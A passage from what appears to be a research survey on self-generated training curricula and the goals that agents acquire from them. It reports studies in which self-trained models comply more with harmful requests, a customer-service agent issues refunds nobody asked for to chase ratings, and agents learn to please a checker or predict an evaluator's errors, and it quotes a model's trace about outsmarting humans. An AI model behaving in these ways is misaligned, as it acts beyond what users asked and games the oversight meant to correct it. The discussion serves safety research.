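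An early preference may also fade if it reduces the agent's reward in later tasks. The same forum post describes an agent rewarded for chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. The agent first chopped whatever it could reach, and later in the same run learned to chop only when more than six trees were left. Greedy chopping had kept reducing its later reward, whereas the maze agent lost no reward by preferring blue diamonds in mazes that contained only a red cross.

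Brown and Young's model makes the same prediction for mazes with a second, worthless object. Each training step lowers the value of that object's features, and lowers it more the more likely the agent is to choose the object. Occasionally adding a blue diamond to the red-cross mazes should therefore gradually weaken the old preference. A generator that searches for high regret would favour those mazes for as long as the agent kept running to the diamond, provided the generator can still place a diamond.

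## Models that write the problems they are trained on

In the maze experiments, the generator and the mouse were separate, so a high regret score never made any of the mouse's actions more likely. A language model can be trained both to write problems and to solve them, so a score for writing good problems changes the same weights it uses to solve them. The model may only get better at writing problems, or it may acquire a goal that nobody intended.

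### One model in two roles

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on short Python puzzles that it wrote itself. Each puzzle involves a program, an input and an output, and the solver has to work out one of the three. In deduction it predicts the output, in abduction it finds an input that produces a given output, and in induction it writes the program from some examples and a short description. The system starts with a pretrained language model and a single program, which returns its input unchanged. The model writes a stock of seed puzzles before training begins.

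1. The model sees a few of its earlier puzzles and writes a different one. For an induction puzzle, it takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description.
2. Python runs the program and records the output as the correct answer. The system rejects programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give different outputs on two runs.
3. The same model attempts the puzzle several times, and Python checks its answers.
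4. A correct answer earns 1. A valid proposal earns a reward that depends on how often the solver succeeded.
5. A reinforcement learning step updates the shared weights using the proposals and the answers together.

With $s$ as the share of attempts that succeeded, the reward for a valid proposal is

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}1-s & \text{when } 0<s<1\\ 0 & \text{when } s\in\{0,1\}\end{cases}$$

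A wrong answer in the right format costs 0.5, and a badly formatted response costs 1.

The paper calls this a learnability reward, but unlike $p(1-p)$, it is highest for puzzles that the model rarely solves. It is closer to the sampled regret of the cheese mazes and has the same limitation, since a puzzle that the model never solves gets no reward.

If the model solves a puzzle with probability $p$ and makes $n$ attempts, the formula gives an average reward of

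$$\mathbb E[r_{\text{propose}}]=(1-p)-(1-p)^n$$

With eight attempts, this is highest when the model succeeds about 26% of the time. With 64 attempts, it is highest at about 6%. The number of attempts therefore determines how hard a puzzle the model learns to write.

### How the generator score enters the weights

Write $\tau$ for a proposed puzzle, $y$ for the model's answer, $y^*$ for the correct one and $\lambda$ for the relative weight of solving. In slightly simplified form, the joint objective is

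$$J(w)=\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi_w^{\text{propose}}}\Big[r_{\text{propose}}(\tau,\pi_w)+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_w^{\text{solve}}}\big[r_{\text{solve}}(y,y^*)\big]\Big]$$

Absolute Zero uses the same weights $w$ to write puzzles and to solve them. The maze methods used the score only to choose practice levels, whereas Absolute Zero keeps every valid puzzle and trains the solver on new puzzles regardless of their scores. The score affects the puzzles only by changing the model that writes them.

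Taken literally, $J$ rewards the model for failing, because a proposal scores higher when the model usually gets it wrong. The actual update doesn't reinforce failure. It compares proposals with other proposals of the same type and answers with other answers of the same type, so it still penalizes whatever produced a wrong answer.

Training the proposer seems to add little to the model's skill. The 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 39.8 on coding and mathematics tests before training and 46.8 after training in both roles. When Zhao and colleagues trained it only on its answers and prompted it to write the puzzles, it averaged 45.4. The exact form of the proposal reward doesn't seem critical either. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) reports that final accuracy was 2% lower with a reward that peaked at a success rate of 50%.

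### Skill at setting problems and a goal of setting them

Chae and colleagues took 800 deduction puzzles from different points in a training run and had both the original model and the trained 7-billion-parameter model answer each one eight times. Both models solved the later puzzles less often and wrote longer answers. Since the solvers stayed the same, the puzzles must have become harder. Comparing them with puzzles from a run that trained only the solver would show how much of the increase in difficulty came from the proposal reward.

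This is evidence of a skill, or at least a habit. If the model also had a goal of setting hard problems, that goal should affect its behaviour outside the proposer's role too. The prompt tells the model which role it is in, so it can learn to write hard puzzles when asked for puzzles and otherwise ignore difficulty. Suppose a teacher asks the trained model for ten exercises that every beginner can solve. A model that pursued hard problems for their own sake would make them too hard, while one with only the skill would write easy ones, and might do it well because it has practised judging difficulty.

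Even then, several goals would fit the training equally well. The solver is always the model itself, so training can't separate "write hard puzzles" from "write puzzles that this particular model usually fails". The reward also can't tell useful difficulty from guesswork. Suppose a program does a very long calculation and returns one of four values. It passes the check because it gives the same output every time, but the solver can only guess and is right a quarter of the time. With eight attempts, the proposal earns 0.65 on average, almost exactly the maximum, and the solver learns nothing about the calculation. This is the T-maze problem again, except that the model now receives a reward for creating it. (The example follows from the formula. It isn't something that the paper reports.)

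Python checks determine the model's reward both for proposing problems and for solving them. By the argument about common drives, training should most consistently reinforce whatever satisfies those checks. Training therefore seems more likely to produce something like the grader-seeking in o3 than an ambition to propose problems, though these experiments don't test for either.

### An alarming line of reasoning

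Zhao and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models they trained with Absolute Zero, occasionally produced worrying text in its reasoning before an answer. In the example they quote, the stated aim is to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They call this an "uh-oh moment" and conclude that such systems still need human oversight.

The trace shows that a model can write such things after training only on coding puzzles. The reward does little to prevent this because it depends on the finished puzzle or answer and its format, not on the content of the reasoning.

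A single trace is very weak evidence of a goal, though. We would need to know how often the original model writes similar things in response to the same prompts. Boastful machines are common in the fiction that language models are pretrained on, and a proposer that gets more reward when solvers fail could describe its job as outsmarting them. Chae and colleagues also found that, with enough attempts per problem, the original model solved at least as many test problems as the trained one. This suggests that self-play mostly makes existing behaviour more frequent, so the original model could already have been capable of writing the sentence.

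What the model did next also matters. If it wrote an ordinary puzzle about sorting a list, we could learn nothing about its behaviour from its stated goal of outsmarting humans. The trace would be much more worrying if such statements became more common during training and predicted what the model did when it had a real opportunity to deceive someone.

### Safety after self-training

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, provide better evidence about the effects of such training. They tested four released Absolute Zero models and the Qwen2.5 models they were trained from. The table shows results before and after self-training. For HarmBench (400 harmful requests), HEx-PHI (300) and SALAD-Bench (more than 21,000), it gives the share of responses that were safe. For RedCode-Gen (160 requests for malicious code), it gives the share of requests that the model refused.

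| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | not tested |
| Base, 14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | not tested |
| Coder, 7B | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coder, 14B | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

Some of these changes are small. A fall of 4.5 points on HarmBench is only 18 requests. But all 14 comparisons go in the same direction, and SALAD-Bench is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. In a separate experiment, Shao and colleagues ran the training themselves for 200 steps on the 7B Base and Coder models, tested them on HarmBench every ten steps, and found that safety declined gradually.

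Shao and colleagues examined the problems and solutions that the 7B Coder model generated for itself and found only harmless coding tasks. Safety also fell in AgentGen, another system that trains on self-generated data, in which a language model invents environments and planning tasks.

They treat self-generated curricula separately. SEAgent learns to operate a computer by practising tasks set by a separate component, which makes them harder as the agent improves. After training, the share of 140 tasks from the RiOSWorld benchmark that it completed unsafely rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. The original agent refused to put a horrific picture into an ordinary video to startle viewers, but the trained agent started editing. Unsafe completions rose from 18.2% to 71.4% in tasks with phishing websites but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% in those with CAPTCHAs, though these figures are rough because each category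 has only about 14 tasks. The agent only carries out the tasks, so a reward for setting them can't explain why it became less safe.

### Agents whose weights stay fixed

A model can also become less safe without any change to its weights. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on harmful tasks, with and without a memory of harmless tasks the models had done. The memory supplied the three most relevant notes at each step. On BrowserART, a set of web tasks, GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful tasks without the memory and 50% with it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 17% to 23%. The rate rose for every model on all three benchmarks. In a second experiment, where the memory kept growing during use, GPT-4o's rate reached 51%. It stayed at 38% when extra instructions of the same length replaced the notes,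 so the increase came from what the notes contained.

The notes recorded how to complete tasks but not when to refuse them. Adding notes about refusing harmful tasks made the agents safer, but it also led them to complete fewer harmless ones.

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated personal assistant that could rewrite its standing instructions, memory procedures or tools. It paired each agent that changed itself with a control that did not. The self-changing agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests and the controls failed none, partly because the search for tests targeted those that the control passed and the self-changing agent failed. Across all the candidate tests, the self-changing agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 (32%) and the controls failed 833 (24%). This comparison is much fairer, although the search still favoured tests that the self-changing agents were likely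 to fail.

In one failure, an agent wrote a tool that removed sensitive details only on request. As in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the model's weights did not change, so the new behaviour depended on text and code that someone could inspect and delete.

Memory can also make an agent appear to have a goal. Shao and colleagues gave a customer-service agent a record of past actions and satisfaction scores. When a customer asked about the exchange policy, the agent issued a refund, citing the 99.5% success rate of refunds. The experimenters tested 40 such cases with memories they had written by hand. GPT-5 took a harmful action in 14 of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39, but none of the seven models tested did so without the memory. A goal of getting high ratings predicts this behaviour quite well, but only while the agent has the memory. A goal that self-training had put into the weights would be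 much harder to find and remove.

### Eroded safety or a new goal

When self-training does change the weights, the decline in safety has two main possible explanations. Practising puzzles may weaken the model's tendency to refuse as a side effect, without giving it any new aim. Or the model may now pursue something that refusals interfere with, such as finishing every task or satisfying the checker.

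The best evidence for erosion is a further experiment by Shao and colleagues, who trained the original 7B Coder model to imitate the correct puzzle solutions from self-play, without any reward. The model's share of safe responses on HarmBench fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, lower than the 63.5% after self-play. The decline therefore requires neither rewarding proposals nor reinforcement learning.

Consistent with this result, Chae and colleagues found that, in public models, imitation training changed more of the weights than self-play did, and self-play changed more than ordinary reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. If safety erodes because weights are overwritten, imitation should erode it more than self-play does.

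The damage also seems fairly easy to repair. Safety training on 1,000 examples raised the self-trained 7B Base model's HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%, not far below its original 64.0%.

The Absolute Zero models started as base models, which haven't had the later training that usually teaches an assistant to refuse, so they probably had little safety training to erode. "Eroded safety training" better describes SEAgent and AgentGen, which started from models that had already had later training.

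Greater competence may also explain some of the results. HEx-PHI counts a response as unsafe only if it carries out the harmful request in full, so a model can score as less safe just by getting better at following instructions. Greater competence can't explain the RedCode-Gen results, where the Coder models had almost stopped refusing.

The goal of finishing every task is the hardest to rule out. None of the training puzzles calls for a refusal, so a model that answers everything earns the same reward as one that answers only harmless requests. A harmful request would in effect be a distinguishing level, but Absolute Zero's level space contains no such requests. Imitating correct solutions would also strengthen a habit of always answering. The imitation experiment is therefore evidence against goals that depend on a reward, such as satisfying the checker, but hardly any evidence against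 the goal of finishing every task.

More tests with harmful requests won't show which reading is right, because the model would comply more often under both readings. A better experiment would train three copies of one safety-trained model for equally long. One copy would learn from both roles, one only from solving the same puzzles, and one from both roles but with the proposal reward favouring *easy* puzzles. The experimenters would then test each copy in situations where the possible goals lead to different behaviour.

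| Explanation | The checker rewards refusing a harmful request | The user cancels a harmless job halfway | A teacher asks for easy exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eroded refusals | Often complies anyway | Stops | Writes easy ones |
| Goal of finishing every task | Complies anyway | Carries on | Writes easy ones |
| Goal of satisfying the checker | Refuses | Does whatever the checker rewards | Writes whatever the checker rewards |
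| Goal of setting hard puzzles | No particular effect | Stops | Makes them too hard |

The model would have to learn from background documents what the checker rewards, as in the o3 experiments, because a statement in the prompt could work as an instruction. The cancelled job is the most useful test because it involves nothing harmful. A model that has only lost its refusals has no reason to keep working, so if the trained model kept working and the original model did not, eroded refusals could not explain the difference.

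## What a designer can shape when tasks are generated

Two goals can lead an agent to behave the same way on every possible training puzzle in Absolute Zero but differently when a job is cancelled. A designer who wants to shape what an agent pursues therefore has to know which goals the generated tasks can distinguish.

### Goals that no level can separate

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state this limit formally. They ask whether training can make an AI system report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs that its developers cannot check. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same optimal policies under every distribution available for training. For a generator with level space $\Theta$, and rewards $R$ and $\tilde R$ for the two goals, this means

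$$\arg\max_{\pi}V^{R}(\pi;\theta)=\arg\max_{\pi}V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\quad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta$$

One example is an agent that labels code as working or broken and is rewarded for matching an engineer's labels. It might learn to report whether the code works, or to predict how the engineer would label it.

| Code | Engineer's label | Agent that reports whether it works | Agent that predicts the engineer |
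|---|---|---|---|
| Works | works | works | works |
| Fails on every input | broken | broken | broken |
| Fails on one rare input | works | broken | works |

If training contains only the first two kinds of code, both agents get full marks. Regret, learnability and novelty all depend on behaviour, so none of them can distinguish the two agents, even if training includes more code of the same two kinds.

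The proof starts with an agent that is optimal for $\tilde R$ everywhere. By assumption, this agent is also optimal for $R$ in training, so a training method that accepts any fully capable agent may produce it. The agent fails in any situation outside training where every policy that is optimal for $\tilde R$ does very badly by $R$.

This shows that training may produce the wrong agent, but not how likely that is. The result covers only training methods that do not favour one fully capable agent over another, and real networks learn some goals more easily than others. In Cheese on a Dish, repeating the dish in the mouse's input was enough to make the mouse favour the dish. The result also applies only to methods that depend on behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest that future work could use the network's internal workings to give feedback, but they offer no solution.

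The designer could generate the third kind of code as well, but somebody would have to label it. Suppose it makes up 1% of training and the engineer always misses the fault. An agent that reports the truth then scores 0.99, and an agent that predicts the engineer scores 1. Friedl and colleagues prove, under some technical conditions, that if the evaluator makes mistakes the agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent will predict the evaluator, so adding this code makes certain a failure that was only possible before.

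So the generator has to reach levels that separate the goals, and the reward has to be right when it gets there.

### Levels written as code

Most UED generators vary a short list of features, such as the positions of walls and cheese. A language model that writes levels as programs can vary much more. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) tested a method of this kind, DiCode, in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights down through a series of floors. Each cycle of DiCode has four steps.

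1. The program picks a stored level that the agent solves at least half the time, but whose existing variants it solves less than a quarter of the time. It favours levels with high learnability.
2. A language model receives a description of this level and the agent's success rates, and describes a new level.
3. The model turns this description into Python code that sets the starting world, some of the rules and a goal.
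4. The agent runs briefly in the new level to weed out code that crashes.

A fifth of the agent's practice stays in the ordinary game. After 2 billion steps, DiCode agents averaged a return of 48.55 in unseen worlds, compared with 41.59 for the best alternative. They defeated a gnome warrior in 15% of episodes, which agents trained by the other methods essentially never did. When the language model could choose the goal but not change the world, the return fell to 42.82. When the model received no information about the parent level or the agent's performance, the return fell to 41.12.

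DiCode also illustrates that an agent may not pursue a level's goal. Craftax rewards easy actions such as eating and collecting resources. Mitsides and colleagues explain that, without a further incentive, agents took these rewards and ignored the level's goal. The language model then couldn't distinguish a level that was too hard from one whose goal the agent was ignoring. The researchers therefore added a bonus for completing the goal, worth at least twice the agent's latest average return in the ordinary game. None of the paper's five ablations removes the bonus, so we don't know how large its effect was.

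These results concern skill. Code can express a level that separates two goals, but a learnability score doesn't specifically favor such levels. The space of possible programs is enormous, but the agent trains only on those the language model tends to write, so the model's tendencies may also create new correlations. For example, if it tends to put iron next to a workbench, an agent could learn to look for workbenches when it needs iron.

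Mitsides and colleagues identify two other limits of DiCode. It works within a fixed game engine, so it can't create entirely new mechanics. It can also keep choosing levels whose outcome depends on chance, just as selecting by learnability would keep choosing the T-maze. They suggest adding a measure of how fast the success rate is changing, which would be zero for such a level.

#### Finding what the levels fail to vary

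A language model could also look directly for variation missing from the training tasks. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, trained a mouse in mazes where the cheese was always in or near the upper right corner. They showed GPT-4 Turbo a sample of 300 runs and asked how the mouse's goal might fail to generalise. In 80% of queries, the model pointed out that training didn't separate the cheese from its location.

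This is less impressive than it sounds, because the cheese's location is only one of eight problems the model raised in the paper's printed example. The others include moving walls, larger mazes and fake cheese. The experimenters already knew which one mattered and acted only on that. A language model may be good at thinking of variations, and a designer who didn't know which mattered could generate levels for all eight and use regret to find the ones the mouse handles badly, provided the reward is right in the new levels.

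### Stating the goal with each level

A designer can also generate a different goal for each level and show it to the agent, as XLand did. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) extended UED to pairs of tasks and levels with a method called ATLAS, which represents each task as a small state machine. For "go to a ball, then go to a red square", the machine moves to its second state when the agent faces a ball and to its final state when the agent then faces a red square, which earns a reward of 1. The agent sees an encoding of the same machine that calculates its reward, so the stated goal always matches the reward.

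If a program picks tasks and levels independently, few of the pairs make sense. For example, a task may require a red door in a level without doors. Only 2.7% of random pairs were solvable, and agents trained on random pairs through domain randomisation learned almost nothing. Agents trained with PLR and ACCEL, which selected pairs by estimated regret, did far better, and the solvable share of both methods' buffers eventually approached 100%. ACCEL's edits could change the task as well as the level, and turning off either kind of edit significantly reduced performance.

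When Furelos-Blanco and colleagues sampled tasks that mentioned only objects present in the level, 83.4% of task-level pairs were solvable. Domain randomisation then did as well as the other methods, solving about 92% of the hand-designed test problems. So regret helped here mainly by filtering out impossible pairs.

That filter can let a mouse succeed without using the task description. In a room whose only object is a ball, every solvable task has to involve the ball, so a mouse that always walks up to the ball and picks it up would complete both "go to the ball" and "pick up the ball". One version of ACCEL began with rooms like this. As levels fill with objects, a mouse that ignores the description should fail more often, and selecting levels by regret should then favour those where it fails.

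Even with many objects, an agent can get by with a crude goal. If a task consists only of visits, a mouse that keeps touring every object will eventually complete it, though being slow loses it some discounted return. A level separates touring from following the instruction only if a wrong move does lasting harm. In one test problem, for example, the agent has to go to a square, but unlocking the blue door to reach one of the squares makes the task impossible. Agents trained by regret did much better on this problem than agents trained with domain randomisation, but the randomised agents could hardly solve anything, so the comparison is weak evidence about goals. It would be more informative to change only the instruction on a fixed level and see whether the agent's route changes.

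### Choosing tasks that people would find interesting

A task generator can produce endless variations that are learnable but trivial. OMNI and its successor OMNI-EPIC address this by using a language model to identify worthwhile tasks. *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) describes both as favouring tasks that are at the edge of the agent's ability and would also interest a human. OMNI-EPIC also writes its environments as code.

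An interest filter gives the designer some influence over what the agent practises, but it assesses the task, not the goal the agent pursues in it. It could even remove the levels that matter most. A maze with the cheese moved six squares to the left is dull, but mazes like it corrected the corner-seeking mouse. This is an inference from how the filter works, and it would be easy to test by adding an interest filter to the cheese worlds.

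Pantè and colleagues instead show a video-language model recordings of the agent's play, its win rate and a list of earlier tasks, and the model picks the next task. In one battle from the strategy game StarCraft, a team gained a clear advantage in numbers and then lost to a single remaining enemy. The team's win rate was 0%, so the battle's learnability was also zero. The model chose to continue with the same battle, and the win rate rose to about 80%. The method worked better with videos than with text alone.

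Recordings could help identify an agent's goals because they show where it goes when it fails. A corner-seeking mouse and a lost mouse both have a success rate of zero, but only the corner-seeking mouse runs straight to the corner every time. Nobody has shown that a model can reliably tell the two apart, though. Pantè and colleagues used the recordings only to choose tasks, and they note that OMNI-EPIC's developers found video models too unreliable even to judge whether an agent had succeeded.

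### When the reward is uncertain in new levels

A designer may be able to generate a new level without knowing how to score it. One response is to keep several hypotheses about the reward. *CoinRun* tests this with an algorithm called ACE, which starts from the usual levels, where the coin is at the far right.

ACE records the first 50 time steps in each of 50 new levels, where the coin may be anywhere, and receives no reward there. It then looks for different reward functions that fit the original levels but disagree about the new ones. It found two, which amounted to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A "prudent" agent trains on the average of the two. Alternatively, a person compares one typical high-scoring image for each reward function and chooses which one the agent trains on.

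The prudent agent got the coin in 65.4% of new levels, and the agent with one human choice got it in 71.7%. The standard agent got it in 59.1%, mostly by accident. In one level, the standard agent passed the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall, while the ACE agent went back for it.

This is consistent with the limit on separating goals. The coin and the wall could be in different places in unlabelled levels from outside the original level space, and the human choice supplied the information that training lacked. The evidence is also limited. ACE is a proprietary algorithm, its owner published the results, and they cover one game with two plausible goals. Choosing among a thousand hypotheses would take about ten answers even with ideal yes-or-no questions, assuming the right hypothesis is on the list.

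Averaging works best when an agent can satisfy every hypothesis. A mouse with time to visit both the cheese and the corner earns the highest average reward by visiting both. If it has time for only one, it earns 0.5 either way, so averaging gives it no reason to prefer the cheese.

#### Feedback from a language model

Nait El Barj and Sautory used GPT-4 to supply the missing reward. They paused the mouse's training two thirds of the way through and ran it in mazes with the cheese placed at random. GPT-4 picked the better run from each pair it was shown. They trained a reward model on GPT-4's choices, then finished the mouse's training in the original mazes with this reward model in place of the usual reward.

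They repeated this for different sizes of the region near the corner where the cheese could appear. In seven cases, the mouse collected more reward in the test mazes than a mouse trained only on the usual reward, and in three there was no difference. The gain was largest at size 4, and there was none at size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner.

We would expect that last result from the formal limit. The reward model had learned from mazes where the cheese and the corner were apart, but the mouse then trained only in mazes where the cheese was in the corner. In those mazes the same route reaches both, so even a reward that correctly favors the cheese can't correct a mouse that seeks the corner.

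GPT-4 correctly judged whether a run had reached the cheese in 77% of cases, where guessing would be right about half the time, but it could solve only 10% of the mazes itself. Nait El Barj and Sautory see this as promising for supervising agents that are more capable than their supervisors. But GPT-4 was still wrong in 23% of cases. If those errors are predictable, the second result of Friedl and colleagues applies, and an agent trained hard enough against such a supervisor would learn to pursue whatever the supervisor rates highly.

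#### Asking for help

An agent might instead stop and ask a person what to do when a level looks unfamiliar. This needs no list of hypotheses, but the agent has to detect that something relevant has changed. If it has learned to ignore the coin, a level with the coin in a new place may look ordinary to it. The agent jumping against the wall might eventually have detected that it was stuck, but by then it had already passed the coin. Asking is therefore more likely to help with a loss of skill, where the agent can detect that it is doing badly, than with a wrong goal, where it may appear to be doing well.

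### Training agents to obey

A designer who can't foresee every goal may do better to train for a disposition that would make any wrong goal easier to correct. In the same essay on agents that train together, Ngo proposes building training environments that favour obedience. If nearly every task rewards following instructions, then by the argument about common drives, obedience should become a strong motivation.

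The main objection is that obedience to the simulated instructors used in training may not transfer to humans. Suppose every instructor is a program that gives short, consistent commands and controls the supply of virtual food. "Do what instructors say", "obey whoever controls the food" and "follow short commands" would all predict the agent's behaviour in training. A human user may ramble, change their mind and control nothing that the agent cares about, but the instructors in the level space never varied in these ways.

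Obedience could also transfer too widely. The agent that learned to follow an expert partner kept following a misleading one despite repeated penalties. An agent trained in the same way to obey might obey anyone, including other agents and people with bad intentions. The comparison is only suggestive because that experiment tested imitation rather than obedience to commands, but it does show that a habit of relying on others can persist after it stops being useful.

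The objection seems serious but not fatal. A designer can vary how the instructors look, how they communicate and what they control, and can include real people in some of the tasks. There should also be tasks where the agent loses resources by obeying, since otherwise it may obey only to get them. It is much harder to generate situations in which the agent could disobey with lasting success, because the designer always controls the simulation. Ngo's proposal includes no experiment, and the objection hasn't been tested directly either.

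### Control and creativity

Each of these methods gives the generator more information about what the designer wants. This could defeat the purpose of open-ended training, which is to produce things the designer didn't think of. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes this as a tension between control and creativity.

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish the designer's ideal objective from the explicit incentives in the algorithm and from the incentives of the agents that result. In ordinary machine learning, the explicit incentive is usually a direct translation of the ideal. For example, someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the explicit incentive is closer to a guess about which conditions will eventually lead to something good. Evolution produced intelligence even though it rewarded only survival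 and reproduction. Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that such indirect influence may make open-ended systems harder to control.

They compare two societies that both want to develop a certain technology. One lets its scientists study anything and publish everything, and may discover new weapons along the way. The other dictates what its scientists study and share, and may never develop the technology. The comparison illustrates the worry fairly, but it doesn't show how much a designer gives up by controlling an actual training run. In the cheese worlds, the designer gave up very little. Allowing ACCEL's edits to move the cheese gave the generator more freedom and also corrected the mouse's goal. The conflict between control and freedom should be sharper when a designer has to rule levels out instead of adding them.

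#### Whether a gap between incentives and goals can be good

Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that a gap between what training rewards and what an agent pursues may sometimes be desirable. Evolution favored humans who left more descendants, yet humans can question their inherited desires and pursue love, justice and knowledge for their own sake. On this view, nearly everything of moral worth exists because humans moved beyond what evolution selected for.

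This offers limited comfort because we are judging the result by human values, which are themselves a product of the gap, so the outcome naturally looks good to us. An AI system that moved beyond its training incentives might be equally pleased with where it ended up, while we might not be. The example shows that a gap can lead to something valuable, but not that it is likely to lead to something the designer would value.

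Ecoffet and colleagues raise the possibility that agents with very different origins could converge on the same moral truths, if objective moral truths exist and a capable reasoner can discover them. But philosophers disagree about whether such truths exist, and an agent could presumably know them without acting on them, so this seems a weak basis for choosing a training method.

#### What breeding and ecology suggest

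Most of their evidence about control comes from biology. Breeders turned wolves into friendly dogs, and an experiment with foxes produced tame animals in only 30 generations. This suggests that a designer could let an open-ended process run and shape its products afterwards. But attempts to intervene in whole ecosystems have often gone badly. An effort to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and the cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were brought in for.

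These cases suggest that selecting for a visible trait in one population is easier than predicting what a new element will do in a whole system. This is plausible for AI too, but the cases are only analogies. The foxes are also a more favourable case than simulated obedience, because the breeders could directly observe the trait they wanted, which was tameness with people.

Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness as requiring that an observer can learn to predict a system's output. A system whose products become incomprehensible to its designers is therefore no longer open-ended for them, however inventive it may be. This makes some human understanding part of the aim, which is reassuring up to a point. But being able to predict the output doesn't mean being able to control it, and someone might predict the next maze quite well without knowing what the mouse will do in it.

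#### Testing how much a designer controls

Ecoffet and colleagues say they have few confident recommendations, and much of their paper proposes experiments that others could run. One is a benchmark for avoiding unwanted discoveries, in which a search would have to find as many new ways of moving as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. Another is to train a controller to achieve an exactly specified aim by choosing the incentives of an open-ended system. This would show how far anyone could steer such a system even if specifying the aim were not a problem.

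Their simplest proposal is to run a search for a while, split it into several copies with different random seeds and see how far the copies diverge. They propose this for the products of the search in general, but the same design would work for acquired goals. An experimenter could split a maze curriculum at several points, let each copy generate its own levels from then on, and test all the resulting mice with the cheese, the dish and the corner in separate places. If the mice performed similarly in training but pursued different things in the test, chance would largely determine their goals under that generator score. If they mostly pursued the same thing, the experimenter could change the generator score, repeat the run and see whether the goal changed too.
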